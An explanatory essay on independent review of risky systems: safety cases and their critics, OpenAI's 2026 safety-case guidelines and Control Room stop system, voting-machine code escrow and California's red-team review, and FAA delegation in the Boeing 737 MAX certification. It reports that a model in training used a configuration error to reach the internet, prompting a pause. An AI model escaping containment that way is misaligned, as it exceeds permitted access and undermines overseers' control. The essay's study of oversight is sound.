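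That proposal relates to the main objection to safety cases, which Leveson made in 2011. Someone who sets out to show that a system is safe looks for evidence that supports that conclusion and explains away the rest, a tendency psychologists call confirmation bias. Leveson thought engineers should instead try to show that a system is unsafe, since they find more hazards when that is their job. She also pointed out that there was hardly any empirical evidence that safety cases work better than other ways of certifying a system.

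One alternative to a safety case is a fixed list of required features and tests, but defenders of safety cases argue that such a list hides the reasoning. A checklist for the pump might accurately record "safety stop tested 3,000 times" without prompting anyone to ask about the shared sensor. Whoever writes the list must also foresee the hazards, which is difficult for a new kind of machine. The defenders' best example is Piper Alpha, where the disaster happened even though the operator and the inspector both had rules to work from.

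Defenders of safety cases accept that authors are biased, and they want hostile reviewers to counter that bias. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, two computer scientists who favour structured arguments, want authors and reviewers to search for "defeaters", or reasons why a claim might be false. They also want a record of the author's answer to each one. A reviewer who expects credit for refuting the argument has less reason to see it as the author does.

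The Nimrod safety case doesn't settle this dispute. The people who wrote it plainly suffered from the bias that Leveson describes, but nobody tried the remedy, since the independent adviser did not read the work. The Therac-25's fault tree doesn't settle it either. It stated the assumption that programming errors could be ignored, as defenders would want, and a hostile reader might have objected to that assumption within an hour.

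A written argument directs even a hostile reviewer's attention to the claims on the page, and she may spend weeks attacking those without thinking of a hazard that the author left out. She would do better to draw up her own list of hazards before reading the author's. This takes time and knowledge of the system, and a client who is late and over budget may not want to pay for it. Her objections also need to have consequences. The offshore regulator can refuse to accept a safety case, which an adviser like QinetiQ cannot do.

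### Safety cases for AI

Researchers have proposed safety cases for AI partly because they don't depend on a settled list of tests, which nobody has for frontier models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. By 2025, some companies had adopted parts of the idea. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes a commitment in Anthropic's policy to develop an "affirmative case" that identifies the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals (goals the developer did not intend) and explains how the company has reduced those risks to acceptable levels.

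OpenAI went further on 28 September 2026, when its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that structured safety documentation should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Earlier that month, the company had paused training of its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines apply only to this kind of training, not to internal or external deployment.

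An AI model can act on other people's computers while it is still in training, whereas an airliner can't hurt anyone during its design. The first approval of a model therefore has to come well before release, when no one yet knows what the finished model will be able to do.

A case should cover three things:

- **Training:** The developer has checked the tasks and graders, so that training does not reward cheating. It also measures whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour in them.
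- **Containment:** The model runs in an isolated environment that red teams keep attacking, and staff keep records of its actions that nobody can alter.
- **Monitoring:** The developer can detect known kinds of misbehaviour while training is under way. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese financial journalist 卜, describes how the review would work. Another member of staff first writes a dissent report, which looks for flaws in the argument and estimates the risk separately, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can stop the run. The leader in charge of the run is responsible for the case and any incidents, and this counts in performance reviews. Internal oversight bodies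 can see the case, and auditors get enough access to check whether it is sound.

The dissent report makes the hostile review that defenders of the method ask for part of the procedure. Requiring a response to it also makes it harder for a training team to leave most hazards open unnoticed. OpenAI's plan for new problems would have helped with the Nimrod too. Under that plan, the company should be ready to pause all affected runs if someone finds a flaw that might invalidate a case, whereas the ministry's team carried on after the duct on XV227 ruptured.

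The main weakness of this process is that the reviewers are not independent. The dissenter and all three named approvers work for OpenAI, so this is internal review by the IEEE's grades, and the dissenter may be criticising a run on which colleagues' careers depend. Giving each approver a veto helps, because one worried person can stop a run. But if all three believe, for example, that the isolated environment is secure, three vetoes may give little more protection than one. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would add the board and members of the technical staff to the approvers, so that the vetoes are not all held at one level of management.

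He also worries that the method lists risks one by one, which is the objection to the pump's first sub-claim. Nobody can show that a list of ways a very capable model might misbehave is complete. He called the guidelines a good aspirational list and far better than current practice, but doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. OpenAI described safety cases as an "aspirational north star". It acknowledged that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

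### What OpenAI has published since

OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October, three days after it published the guidelines, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then it had tightened its security and cut the models off from the internet. Three days is little time to write a full case, have a colleague challenge it and answer the objections, although the teams may have started earlier.

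By November, OpenAI had built safety cases into its computer systems. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, which the company announced that month to track its research jobs and stop them when necessary. Every research job in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case. The job gets an identification number, which the system checks whenever the job requests output from a model. Once someone decides to stop a job, the model can produce no more output for it after at most 35 seconds. These checks make the paperwork harder to skip, but the software can confirm only that someone approved a safety case, not that they read it.

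OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, says that the company has introduced safety cases and that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before external release. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them. OpenAI has also engaged outside assessors, whose work it describes as "complementing our safety cases" (quoted in thezvi, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

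OpenAI does not appear to have published a completed case by late November 2026. The September guidelines call for public disclosure of findings after serious incidents, but under them only internal bodies and auditors can see the cases. Some of the contents would help an attacker, which is a reasonable argument for withholding parts of a case. A redacted version could still show the main claims, the assumptions, the dissenter's objections and the replies. Without these, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's reviewers are doing what QinetiQ failed to do.

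## Secret voting-machine code: escrow, then outside attack, 1989 to 2007

American voters had to rely on other people's assurances that voting machines were safe long before anyone wrote a safety case for AI. Anyone can watch people count paper ballots, but when a computer counts them, an observer sees only the total. The machines' vendors treated their source code, the human-readable form of a program, as a trade secret. In 2006, Joseph Lorenzo Hall, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, compared this to the enclosure of common land in England.

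Election officials relied on laboratories called Independent Testing Authorities, which checked whether a system met federal standards. An association of state election directors approved the laboratories, but the vendors hired and paid them. According to Hall, federal certification took between two months and a year and cost $150,000 to $400,000 per system. The vendors' non-disclosure agreements covered everything the testing produced, so a county official could learn that a system had passed but not how hard the laboratory had tried to make it fail.

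Despite their name, these laboratories were not financially independent of the companies whose products they tested. They also lacked part of what the IEEE calls managerial independence, because they could not freely send their findings to the officials who needed them. Hall reports that certified machines had lost votes on election day and that critical parts of some systems had passed through certification unexamined.

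Vendors said the laboratories' work had to stay confidential because disclosure would harm their intellectual property and make their systems less secure. Security experts have long rejected the security argument as a general principle, because a system that relies on secrecy to be safe is no longer safe once a single employee reveals how it works.

### How escrow works in California

Source code escrow, in which a third party holds a copy of the code, lets a vendor keep the code secret while making it harder to change unnoticed. The California Secretary of State's *California Code of Regulations* sets out the procedure:

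1. The vendor deposits the source code for everything that lays out the ballot, records and counts votes, reports results and logs events. It includes instructions for compiling the code, which means translating it into the form that a machine runs, and a list of compatible off-the-shelf products.
2. The vendor must do this before any county uses the system in an election. Within five working days of the deposit, it certifies to each affected county that the deposit is complete, with a copy to the Secretary of State, who is California's chief elections official.
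3. A certified escrow company stores the code at an approved site in California. The company and the vendor may not have any financial interest in each other, and a county may not store its own code.
4. Once a county has used the code in an election, nobody may alter the deposit. The vendor has to deposit any new version before its first use, and the old one stays in storage for at least as long as the law requires for other materials from that election.
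5. A court can order access during an investigation or prosecution, and must name each person who may read the code. The Secretary of State can also audit a deposit for cause, or gain access if the escrow company fails to look after it.

The regulations require the storage room to stay between 60 and 72 degrees Fahrenheit, with humidity between 35 and 45 percent, and allow state inspectors to arrive without notice. But the escrow company does not have to verify the contents, so if a vendor sends the wrong version of its code, by accident or on purpose, the company may store it for years.

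The statute behind these rules addresses this weakness by taking the vendor out of the delivery. Counsel Stack's *California § 19212*, as amended in 2025, requires an exact copy of the approved code to go directly from the testing agency to the escrow facility within ten business days of certification. It also gives the Secretary of State wider access than the regulations do, including to check whether the software on a machine is identical to the certified version. The regulations still describe a deposit by the vendor, but they cannot override the statute.

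Businesses use escrow for a different purpose. A company that depends on a supplier's software may worry that the supplier will go bankrupt, so it asks for a deposit of the source code to maintain the software itself. It needs the code to be complete and readable, and usually has no reason to suspect that the supplier has secretly swapped it.

California's regulations also aim to let a county keep using a system if the vendor can no longer maintain it, unless the contract between them provides otherwise. However, the vendor can stop the county from getting the code by sending the escrow company a sworn statement that the conditions for access have not been met.

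### What a comparison can prove

An examiner checks a voting machine against the deposit by compiling the deposited code and comparing the result with the software on the machine. She has to use the same compiler and settings as the vendor, because different ones can produce different machine code from the same source. California's statute therefore requires instructions that let a neutral third party reproduce the certified software exactly.

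The examiner relies on two comparisons, one between the deposited code and the code the state approved, and one between the code on the machine and the deposit. If she makes only the second, a vendor could pass by depositing an unapproved version and installing it on its machines.

A mismatch shows that the county is not using the software the state approved, but it does not show why. Someone may have tampered with the machine, or a technician may have installed an update without waiting for approval. Officials have grounds to investigate in either case.

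A match provides much less reassurance, because a comparison can detect only changes made after approval. It cannot detect a mistake, or a deliberate trick, that was already in the code when the reviewers approved it. Suppose the program keeps each candidate's total in a counter that cannot go above 32,767, and the next vote makes the total negative. If neither the vendor nor the laboratory noticed, the approved code, the deposit and every machine in the county contain the same mistake, so they all match. Howard Strauss, a computer specialist at Princeton University, raised this objection to escrow in 1989.

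Even a mismatch between escrowed and certified code can be hard to interpret, as it was with Los Angeles County's InkaVote system. The vendor, Election Systems & Software (ES&S), had deposited its code in escrow. In 2007 Lowell Finley, California's deputy secretary of state, found that the deposit differed from the code the state had certified the year before (Zambon, 2007, *Questions persist about California vote system review*). He said this might have broken state election law. ES&S blamed a typographical error. Conny McCormack, the county clerk, complained that Finley had gone to the media without first asking the company to explain.

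ES&S may have been telling the truth, but the public explanation did not make clear whether the typing mistake was in a version number, which would be harmless, or in the program itself, which could change how it works. Even an innocent mistake would have undermined the escrow, because anyone who later checked the county's machines against the deposit would have been using the wrong code.

Escrow did help the state get ES&S's code for a new review. The company had been slow to provide it, but delivered it a few days after officials started trying to get it from the escrow facility.

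### Code that the vendor could not hand over

An escrow deposit or a code review may also be incomplete because someone other than the vendor owns part of the system. In August 2005 North Carolina passed a law requiring vendors to make "all source code" in their voting systems available for review, including that of third-party software such as the operating system.

Diebold Election Systems sued the state's Board of Elections to stop the requirement from taking effect. According to Hall (2006), in *State legislation and regulation*, one of its concerns was that it had no right to provide access to the third-party code in its machines. The court dismissed the case on 30 November, finding no dispute about what the law said or meant. Hall was unsure whether the state would enforce the requirement.

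Diebold could not publish or lend out another company's software. But the operating system controls the machine that runs the vote-counting program, so a fault or malicious change there could affect the count even if Diebold's own code was correct. A reviewer who never sees the operating system's code has to trust its maker, which may have no contract with the state.

California's current law is less strict, including commercial and other third-party software in the deposit only if it is "available and able to be disclosed" by the vendor or the county. This makes the law easier to obey but leaves some software that reviewers can't examine. North Carolina's rule would have let them examine that software too, but only if vendors could get their suppliers' permission or build machines from software they were free to disclose.

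### California's top-to-bottom review

Debra Bowen, a state senator, promised during her 2006 campaign for California secretary of state to re-examine voting systems that the state had already approved. After she won, she hired the University of California to organise the work. David Wagner, a computer scientist at the Berkeley campus, oversaw the review of source code and documents. Matt Bishop, a computer scientist at the Davis campus, oversaw the red teams, which attacked the machines to find weaknesses before others did. AI developers later adopted the same method for their models.

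California expected to spend $1.8 million on the top-to-bottom review, about 0.4% of the roughly $450 million it had spent or set aside for new voting equipment. The California Secretary of State's *Frequently Asked Questions About Secretary of State Debra Bowen’s Top-To-Bottom Review* (2007) put the cost at about $262,000 per system, which the state would split with the vendor. Vendors still helped pay for the checking, as they had with the federal laboratories, but they now paid the state, which chose the university that assembled the teams. A later experiment with auditors in India suggests that this kind of change matters.

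According to Blaze, in *California voting systems code review now released*, 42 researchers took part. They covered three systems, made by Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia:

- Document reviewers, in teams of two or three, read the vendors' manuals, the state's earlier test results and the reports of the federal laboratories.
- Source code reviewers looked for flaws that could let someone change votes, results or logs, or prevent people from voting. Their teams had four members for Hart, six for Diebold and eight for Sequoia.
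- Red teams attacked working equipment. They considered both insiders with access to the whole election system and outsiders, such as voters and poll workers, with much less.

A separate team tested whether people with disabilities could use the machines. The red teams and code reviewers were supposed to share their findings so that one group could test weaknesses the other suspected.

Bowen tried to protect trade secrets without hiding the review. All reviewers had to sign non-disclosure agreements. They locked the equipment in a cage when they were not using it, and Bowen could not enter the red teams' workspace without an escort. Up to 40 visitors at a time could watch the red teams on four cameras with the sound muted. Bishop's (2007) security plan separated the computers that held secret material from those connected to the internet, and used red and green labels to tell them apart.

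The schedule was rushed. California generally required six months' notice before the state could withdraw approval of a voting system, and it had moved its presidential primary to 5 February 2008, so Bowen had to decide by early August. Officially the review ran from 31 May to 20 July 2007, but Bishop said the study did not start until mid-June and Bowen's office refused to extend it under any circumstances.

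Vendors used up part of that time by delivering code late. The state had asked for it by late April, but McCormack said Diebold's arrived on 8 June and Hart's on 15 June, which left about six weeks to review Diebold's and five to review Hart's. Matt Blaze, who led the Sequoia code review, said his team spent its first week waiting for code and was working around the clock by the end. Some documents reached the red teams on 13 July, too late to be useful, and some software that would have helped never arrived.

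### What the reviewers found

Bishop (2007) reported to the state in *Overview of Red Team Reports* that the red teams could compromise all three systems. The code reviewers then found the causes, which included design flaws and programming mistakes in the software (Wagner, *Report on the California top-to-bottom review*). Many of these problems involved cryptography, the mathematical techniques that keep data secret and reveal whether anyone has altered it.

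| System | Code reviewers' conclusion | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Diebold | It "does not meet the requirements for a security-critical system" | One password was "diebold". The touchscreen stored votes in the order people cast them, which endangered the secret ballot |
| Hart | One person could probably carry out many of the attacks, and officials would find them extremely hard to detect | Some parts had no cryptographic protection. The audit log could help someone work out the order of votes |
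| Sequoia | "Virtually every important software security mechanism is vulnerable to circumvention" | The company's own method of encrypting passwords only added three letters. Reviewers found no cryptography that did its job |

In all three systems, malicious software could spread from one voting machine to the rest of the county's, which made the flaws much more serious. Someone stuffing ballot boxes has to repeat the work at every polling place, but infecting one of these machines might have affected the whole county at the next election. Bishop and Wagner (2007), in *Risks of e-voting*, estimated that on some of the systems a voter could introduce the software in less than a minute.

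They also found the flaws "surprisingly similar" across the three systems. Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, noticed this too and listed several mistakes the companies shared, including encryption keys that nobody could change and poorly protected databases. Knight and Leveson found a similar pattern in their 27 student programs, although the voting companies were not in an experiment and may have had shared influences that nobody controlled for. Buying machines from a second vendor would have given a county less protection than it might have expected.

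The federal laboratories had certified all of these systems. Some of the flaws were so elementary that an ordinary reviewer could probably have caught them. The vendors paid the laboratories, which may have made the testing less thorough, but Hall also describes the federal standards as weak and out of date, so even an honest laboratory could have approved these machines.

Escrow would not have revealed these problems either. Even if a county had confirmed that every Diebold machine matched the deposited code, a machine could still have had "diebold" as a password.

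### Whether the attacks were realistic

Vendors criticised the red team reports mainly because the tests ignored the precautions taken in a real election. Poll workers watch the machines, officials seal them, and counties record who has handled them. Bishop's teams deliberately made no assumptions about these precautions because they wanted to know what the machines could withstand by themselves.

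Blaze replied that the red teams had not succeeded by cheating. The source code showed that the machines' built-in protections did not work properly, and he thought officials would find it very hard to make up for this with procedures. The federal advisory committee whose guidance Bowen followed had also wanted testers to consider insiders, including vendor employees. An insider might be one of the people responsible for the seals and records.

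The vendors were right that an attack in a laboratory does not show how likely it is at a polling place. The review showed which attacks were possible but did not test how often real officials would catch them. However, some procedures were weaker than they looked. When other experts examined InkaVote later that year, they used household chemicals and simple tools to remove its wire and paper seals without damaging them, and could put them back without anyone noticing.

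The most convincing procedure works even if the software is completely wrong. Bishop and Wagner recommended paper records that voters can check and that officials audit by hand after each election. Such an audit can reveal a false total whether it came from an attacker, a programming error or a broken machine. When they wrote, only 16 states required one.

County officials objected instead that some reviewers had already criticised electronic voting. A spokeswoman for Sequoia hoped for an even mix of critics and industry experts. Asking for reviewers' backgrounds is reasonable, and the state published them. But anyone who had studied these machines closely would probably have an opinion about them, and the reviewers' findings were mostly about code that another expert could check. Bowen's plan also called for security specialists who had never worked on voting systems.

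### Approval with conditions

On 3 August 2007 Bowen withdrew approval of the Diebold, Hart and Sequoia systems and immediately reapproved them with new conditions. The day before, the computer scientist Avi Rubin had written in *California source code study results* (2007) that the reports should mark the end of these machines in public elections.

Bowen had few good alternatives. Counties had already bought the machines, and the primary was six months away. San Mateo County planned to count by hand if it lost its Hart machines, but its election manager said it could not finish within the 28 days the law allowed. McCormack had no contingency plan, because Los Angeles had "a federally certified system". If the same reviewers had examined the machines before the counties bought them, the state could have refused approval at a much lower cost.

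ES&S did not deliver everything needed for the review of InkaVote until 26 June, which left too little time to test it. In *More on the California Voting Machine Review*, the security expert Bruce Schneier argued that a vendor could exploit this kind of delay by holding back its most vulnerable code for weeks, getting a short and unsuccessful review, and letting the state announce that its system had survived rigorous testing. He thought the review had found so much in so little time only because the machines were so bad, and that a better system with one well-hidden flaw might have passed.

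Schneier first wrote that vendors had faced no penalty for refusing to cooperate. He updated his post the next day, after Bowen withdrew approval of InkaVote because the company had failed to cooperate. Under her order, preventing a review was enough to make a system unacceptable. This is a sensible rule for any review that depends on the developer's help, because without it developers with more to hide would have more reason to delay.

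The withdrawal was to apply from the February 2008 primary onwards, but Bowen gave InkaVote conditional approval on 2 January, a month before it took effect. Diebold and Hart had also sent their code late, and McCormack complained of a double standard.

ES&S was late, and the university's contract no longer covered the work, so the state hired another firm, which brought in the security company atsec to examine the code and attack the machines. The reviewers found serious design flaws, including weak cryptography and software that could have let an attacker change the election results database. The California Secretary of State's *Conditional Approval of Election Systems and Software Inka Vote Plus* allowed Los Angeles to use the machines to warn voters about mistakes on their ballots, but not to record or count the official votes.

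Before the primary, officials also had to reinstall all the software, using voting programs obtained directly from the federal laboratory or the Secretary of State. This addressed the doubt about versions raised by the escrow discrepancy. Other conditions banned internet connections and required at least two officials or poll workers to carry out or observe critical steps such as sealing a machine. Bowen in effect accepted the vendors' argument that procedures could make up for some weaknesses in the machines, but she wrote the procedures down and made them compulsory.

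Some of these compromises lasted for twelve years after the review. The California Secretary of State withdrew approval of the last Diebold systems, by then sold under the name Premier, on 27 August 2019.

### Between secrecy and publication

Publishing the code would be the obvious remedy if secrecy had let such poor software through. Legislators in several places had considered this before the California review. A Wisconsin bill would originally have let anyone see the code that a municipality used to count votes, but lawmakers changed it to require escrow instead. A 2006 California bill, which the vendors' trade association opposed, would have barred the state from approving any system whose workings were not fully public.

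The Australian Capital Territory had tried publishing its voting code. It commissioned a system for its 2001 election from Software Improvements, which released the code under an open licence. Outside researchers found a bug, and the company wrote its own fix instead of using theirs. The company later dropped the open licence, partly to protect its intellectual property, although the territory's electoral commissioner wanted future versions to remain just as accessible.

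Hall saw a particular danger in publishing voting code because voting machines are hard to update. The maker of an ordinary program can often release a fix within days of a flaw being found, but in most states any change to voting software needs new federal and state approval before a county can install it. If a flaw became public three weeks before an election, attackers might be able to use it before officials could fix it, so counties would need a plan for postponing the election or counting paper ballots by hand.

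Hall also thought that a state could run into legal trouble if it published code that vendors had submitted in confidence. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.*, the US Supreme Court held that the government could owe a company compensation for disclosing trade secrets that the company had reasonably expected it to protect. Hall proposed announcing disclosure rules in advance and applying them only to new submissions, so that vendors could remove any trade secrets first.

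For the time being, he recommended giving qualified reviewers the full code under contract, not just the critical parts, because the parts left out could contain mistakes or malicious instructions. In return for this restricted access, everything the reviewers wrote would have to be public and unredacted. He argued that most voters cannot read source code and would have to rely on experts even if it were published.

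Under Hall's plan, the state or the vendor decides which experts are qualified to review the code, and voters have to accept that choice. If the code were published, a voter who distrusted the state's reviewers could look for others, and even an unknown graduate student could prove the reviewers wrong. Hall acknowledged that limited disclosure would not allow general public scrutiny, and presented it as a cautious first step.

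The California review came close to what Hall had proposed, and he served on one of its document teams. It also showed that his two conditions can conflict. Bishop and Wagner had to explain in their public reports how bad the problems were without giving readers a "road map" for an attack. An unredacted report on machines that counties were about to use might have done some of the harm that keeping the code private was meant to prevent.

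Withholding a few technical details for this reason is easier to defend than withholding a whole report. The red team and source code reports came out within two weeks of the end of the review, but the document reviewers' reports had still not appeared on 11 September, according to *Only Three-Quarters Of the Review Reports Have Been Released* (Gideon, 2007). The Secretary of State's press office could not say when they would. The state eventually published them, but the reviewers could not set the date.

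## Reviewers employed or paid by the firm they review, 2005 to 2020

Vendors paid the laboratories that certified American voting machines, but the laboratories were at least separate companies. In American aviation, many of the people who check a new aeroplane on the government's behalf work for the company that designed it.

A manufacturer needs approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before it can sell a new type of aircraft in the United States. The law lets the agency delegate much of the checking, and it has done so for more than 50 years. In 2005 it set up the present programme, Organization Designation Authorization, under which a manufacturer runs a special unit of its own employees. These employees, known as designees, represent the FAA while the manufacturer pays their salaries. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development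 & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) explains the division of work:

1. The manufacturer's ordinary engineers produce tests and analyses to show that the design complies with the rules.
2. The FAA decides which checks to keep and which to delegate. It should keep new or safety-critical features and delegate familiar, low-risk ones.
3. For a delegated item, a designee examines the evidence and decides on the FAA's behalf whether the design complies.
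4. The FAA reviews the designees' work, concentrating on the riskier parts, and issues a type certificate, which approves the design.

Each finished aeroplane then needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to operate. The FAA can delegate this step too.

A regulator can delegate more of the review to the firm as a project proceeds. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the design, it had delegated 79 of 91.

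### The case for delegation

The manufacturer's engineers have often worked on an aeroplane for years and know it better than any official could. The FAA employs about 400 certification engineers, while Boeing has at least 40,000 engineers, according to View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*. If the FAA had to check everything itself, it would have to hire many of those engineers or take much longer over each design. Most other countries' aviation authorities also delegate checks.

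The safety record had also been very good. From 2010 to 2018, only one passenger died in an accident on an American airline. In May 2019, after both MAX crashes, the FAA's acting head, Dan Elwell, was still reminding foreign regulators of this record, which covered 90 million flights.

The good record of airliners in those years is weaker evidence for the 2005 programme than it looks, because most of the airliners in service were designs that the FAA had approved before the programme began. A good record with familiar designs also doesn't show that designees will assess an unfamiliar feature well.

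Delegation saves the regulator work only if the regulator can still supervise the designees. The FAA's Boeing office had 45 employees to oversee about 1,500 designees. Only 24 of the 45 were engineers, six of them senior, and the engineers also had to check the work the FAA had not delegated. In February 2017, the month before the FAA certified the 737 MAX, three unions representing FAA staff warned that a planned reorganisation would cut engineers' involvement in overseeing certification by 60%. The unions thought it went against human nature to assume that a company with a lot of money at stake would always judge its own designs correctly.

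### What went wrong with the 737 MAX

The MAX was an update of an airliner the FAA first certified in 1967. On 29 October 2018 a MAX flying as Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 another, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157.

Boeing had given the MAX larger engines than its predecessor and positioned them differently, which made the nose tend to rise in some conditions. To counter this, it added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without any command from the pilots. In both crashes:

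1. A faulty sensor reported that the nose was much too high relative to the oncoming air. The aeroplane had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time and did not compare them.
2. MCAS responded by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, which pushed the nose down.
3. The pilots used switches to bring the nose back up. MCAS then reset and, because the sensor was still wrong, pushed the nose down again.

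This happened four times on the Ethiopian flight and more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight, until the pilots could no longer recover.

Boeing first designed MCAS for a rare high-speed manoeuvre. In March 2016, after flight tests, it extended the software to low speeds and let it move the stabiliser by up to about 2.5 degrees at a time, instead of 0.6. Boeing did not repeat its analyses of what would happen if one or more parts failed. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved the change. He later told congressional staff that he had not known MCAS used a single sensor or could activate repeatedly, and that he had relied on the advice of the programme's engineers.

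The FAA commissioned a team that included NASA and nine other aviation authorities to review the MAX's certification. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete function in the documents Boeing submitted. Information about MCAS was spread over many documents, some of which still described the earlier version. The rules for updating an old design made this easier to miss, because they required Boeing to reassess the parts it had changed and the areas those changes affected, but not every interaction across the aeroplane.

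### Four seconds or ten

Boeing's argument that MCAS was safe depended on how quickly pilots would react. The FAA does not allow any single failure to be catastrophic, so a design that relied on one sensor could be acceptable only if pilots could deal with a false reading before it became dangerous.

FAA guidance assumed that pilots would respond to this kind of problem within four seconds. Boeing also assumed, as was standard, that they would act immediately to relieve heavy forces on the controls. But in November 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated in a simulator, and judged the result "catastrophic". A test pilot is probably better prepared for a malfunction than an airline pilot who has never heard of the system. The crews of the two flights also faced several other warnings at once, which the simulator test may not have reproduced.

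This result alone should have reopened the argument. Boeing recorded it in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, so the company had not forgotten it.

### What Boeing did not disclose

The House committee found that several facts had not reached the people who needed them.

| What Boeing knew | From when | Who did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Its test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS | November 2012 | The FAA, airlines and pilots, as far as the committee could find |
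| MCAS had become more powerful at low speeds | March 2016 | The FAA officials who decided what the pilots' manual had to include |
| A warning that the two sensors disagreed did not work on over 80% of MAX aircraft | August 2017 | The FAA, airlines and pilots, until after the Lion Air crash |
| The aeroplane had MCAS at all | Early in the programme | Most pilots, until after the Lion Air crash |

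Hours after Boeing's managers approved the stronger version of MCAS, the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. FAA officials agreed without knowing about the stronger version. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

Boeing had a financial reason to make MCAS seem unimportant. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aeroplane if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had ordered 200 and could buy another 191, so the discount could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. In 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might have led to more certification work and training. A designee agreed with the plan.

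### The designees who noticed

Boeing's designees had the expertise that supporters of delegation expect. In 2015 one of them asked whether MCAS was vulnerable if a single sensor failed. In June 2016, after a test flight in which the software worked against the pilot, a designee raised concerns about repeated activation and false readings. These were the main technical causes of both crashes. His colleagues, especially the test pilots, dismissed his concerns, and he did not tell the FAA about them.

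At least four designees also knew about the 10-second simulator result, and the committee found no evidence that any of them reported it to the FAA. Another designee knew that Boeing was delivering aircraft with the broken warning and agreed to wait until 2020 for the repair. Not all of this broke the rules, because designees often had no duty to pass on what they knew.

Some of Boeing's designees, the employees who reviewed its aircraft on the FAA's behalf, may have been afraid to speak up. In a Boeing survey from November 2016, 39% of the designees who answered said they had experienced "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The FAA already had reason to be concerned, and in a 2015 settlement it had required the two most senior people in Boeing's designee unit to stop advocating for the company.

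The designees most clearly lacked managerial and financial independence. Boeing employed and paid them, and they could suffer for taking bad news to the government. Their technical independence was also limited because they shared tools, data and assumptions with the designers, though at least one was still able to see the flaw.

Boeing didn't pay the FAA's staff, but they knew too little about MCAS to form their own view of it. The company also had some influence over the agency, whose managers had overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour on other matters, including lightning protection on the 787. In a 2020 survey of the FAA's safety staff, 49% of respondents did not expect the agency to address safety concerns.

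The two investigations differ on how much to blame delegation. The House committee's Democratic staff, who wrote its report, concluded that the FAA had delegated too much. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought the amount of delegation did not in itself compromise safety if the FAA was sufficiently involved. The decision about the pilots' manual supports the second view, because the FAA made it directly and still got it wrong. But an agency that delegates almost everything will find it harder to know which questions to ask.

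### How Boeing and the FAA replied

Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification had complied with the regulations. Boeing told the committee that it had not been required to share the documents containing the simulator result. In January 2019, after the first crash, Boeing wrote to the FAA that its reasons for leaving MCAS out of the training manual were still valid, because the software did not affect the knowledge or skills that pilots needed.

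MCAS also malfunctioned on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, but a third pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. This gives Boeing some support because it shows that recovery was possible, but it is poor evidence that an ordinary crew of two would manage it. The captain didn't record in the maintenance log that they had cut the power, so the next crew didn't learn how the earlier crew had recovered.

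The international team found it difficult to tell whether Boeing had fully shown that it complied with the rules, and asked the FAA to re-examine three of them. It also argued that complying with every rule does not guarantee safety when systems can interact in ways that the people who wrote them did not foresee. Elwell conceded in May 2019 that Boeing and the FAA should have classed MCAS as safety-critical.

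In December 2018, after the first MAX crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a repair to MCAS the fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing over 2,900 people. The agency still let the MAX fly, and defended that decision by saying it lacked the data to justify grounding the plane. It seems to have expected Boeing to finish the repair in time. It grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, following China, the European Union and Canada.

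The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020. FAA (2022) lists MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and its power over the stabiliser as the first three safety issues the agency reviewed. The revised software compares the two sensors and activates only once each time both show the nose is too high.

### The 2020 law and delegation in 2026

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but changed its terms:

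- The FAA has to approve new designees at aircraft manufacturers, and gives them advisers of its own to consult.
- A supervisor at an airliner manufacturer breaks the law by interfering with a designee's work.
- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of any system that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command.
- The FAA may not delegate the approval of a critical design feature until it has checked the underlying assumptions about how people will behave.

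The last two rules would have made it much harder to keep the 10-second result inside Boeing. The first two make designees more independent of their managers. None of the rules makes designees financially independent, because the manufacturer still pays them. A supervisor who holds back a promotion may also be hard to catch.

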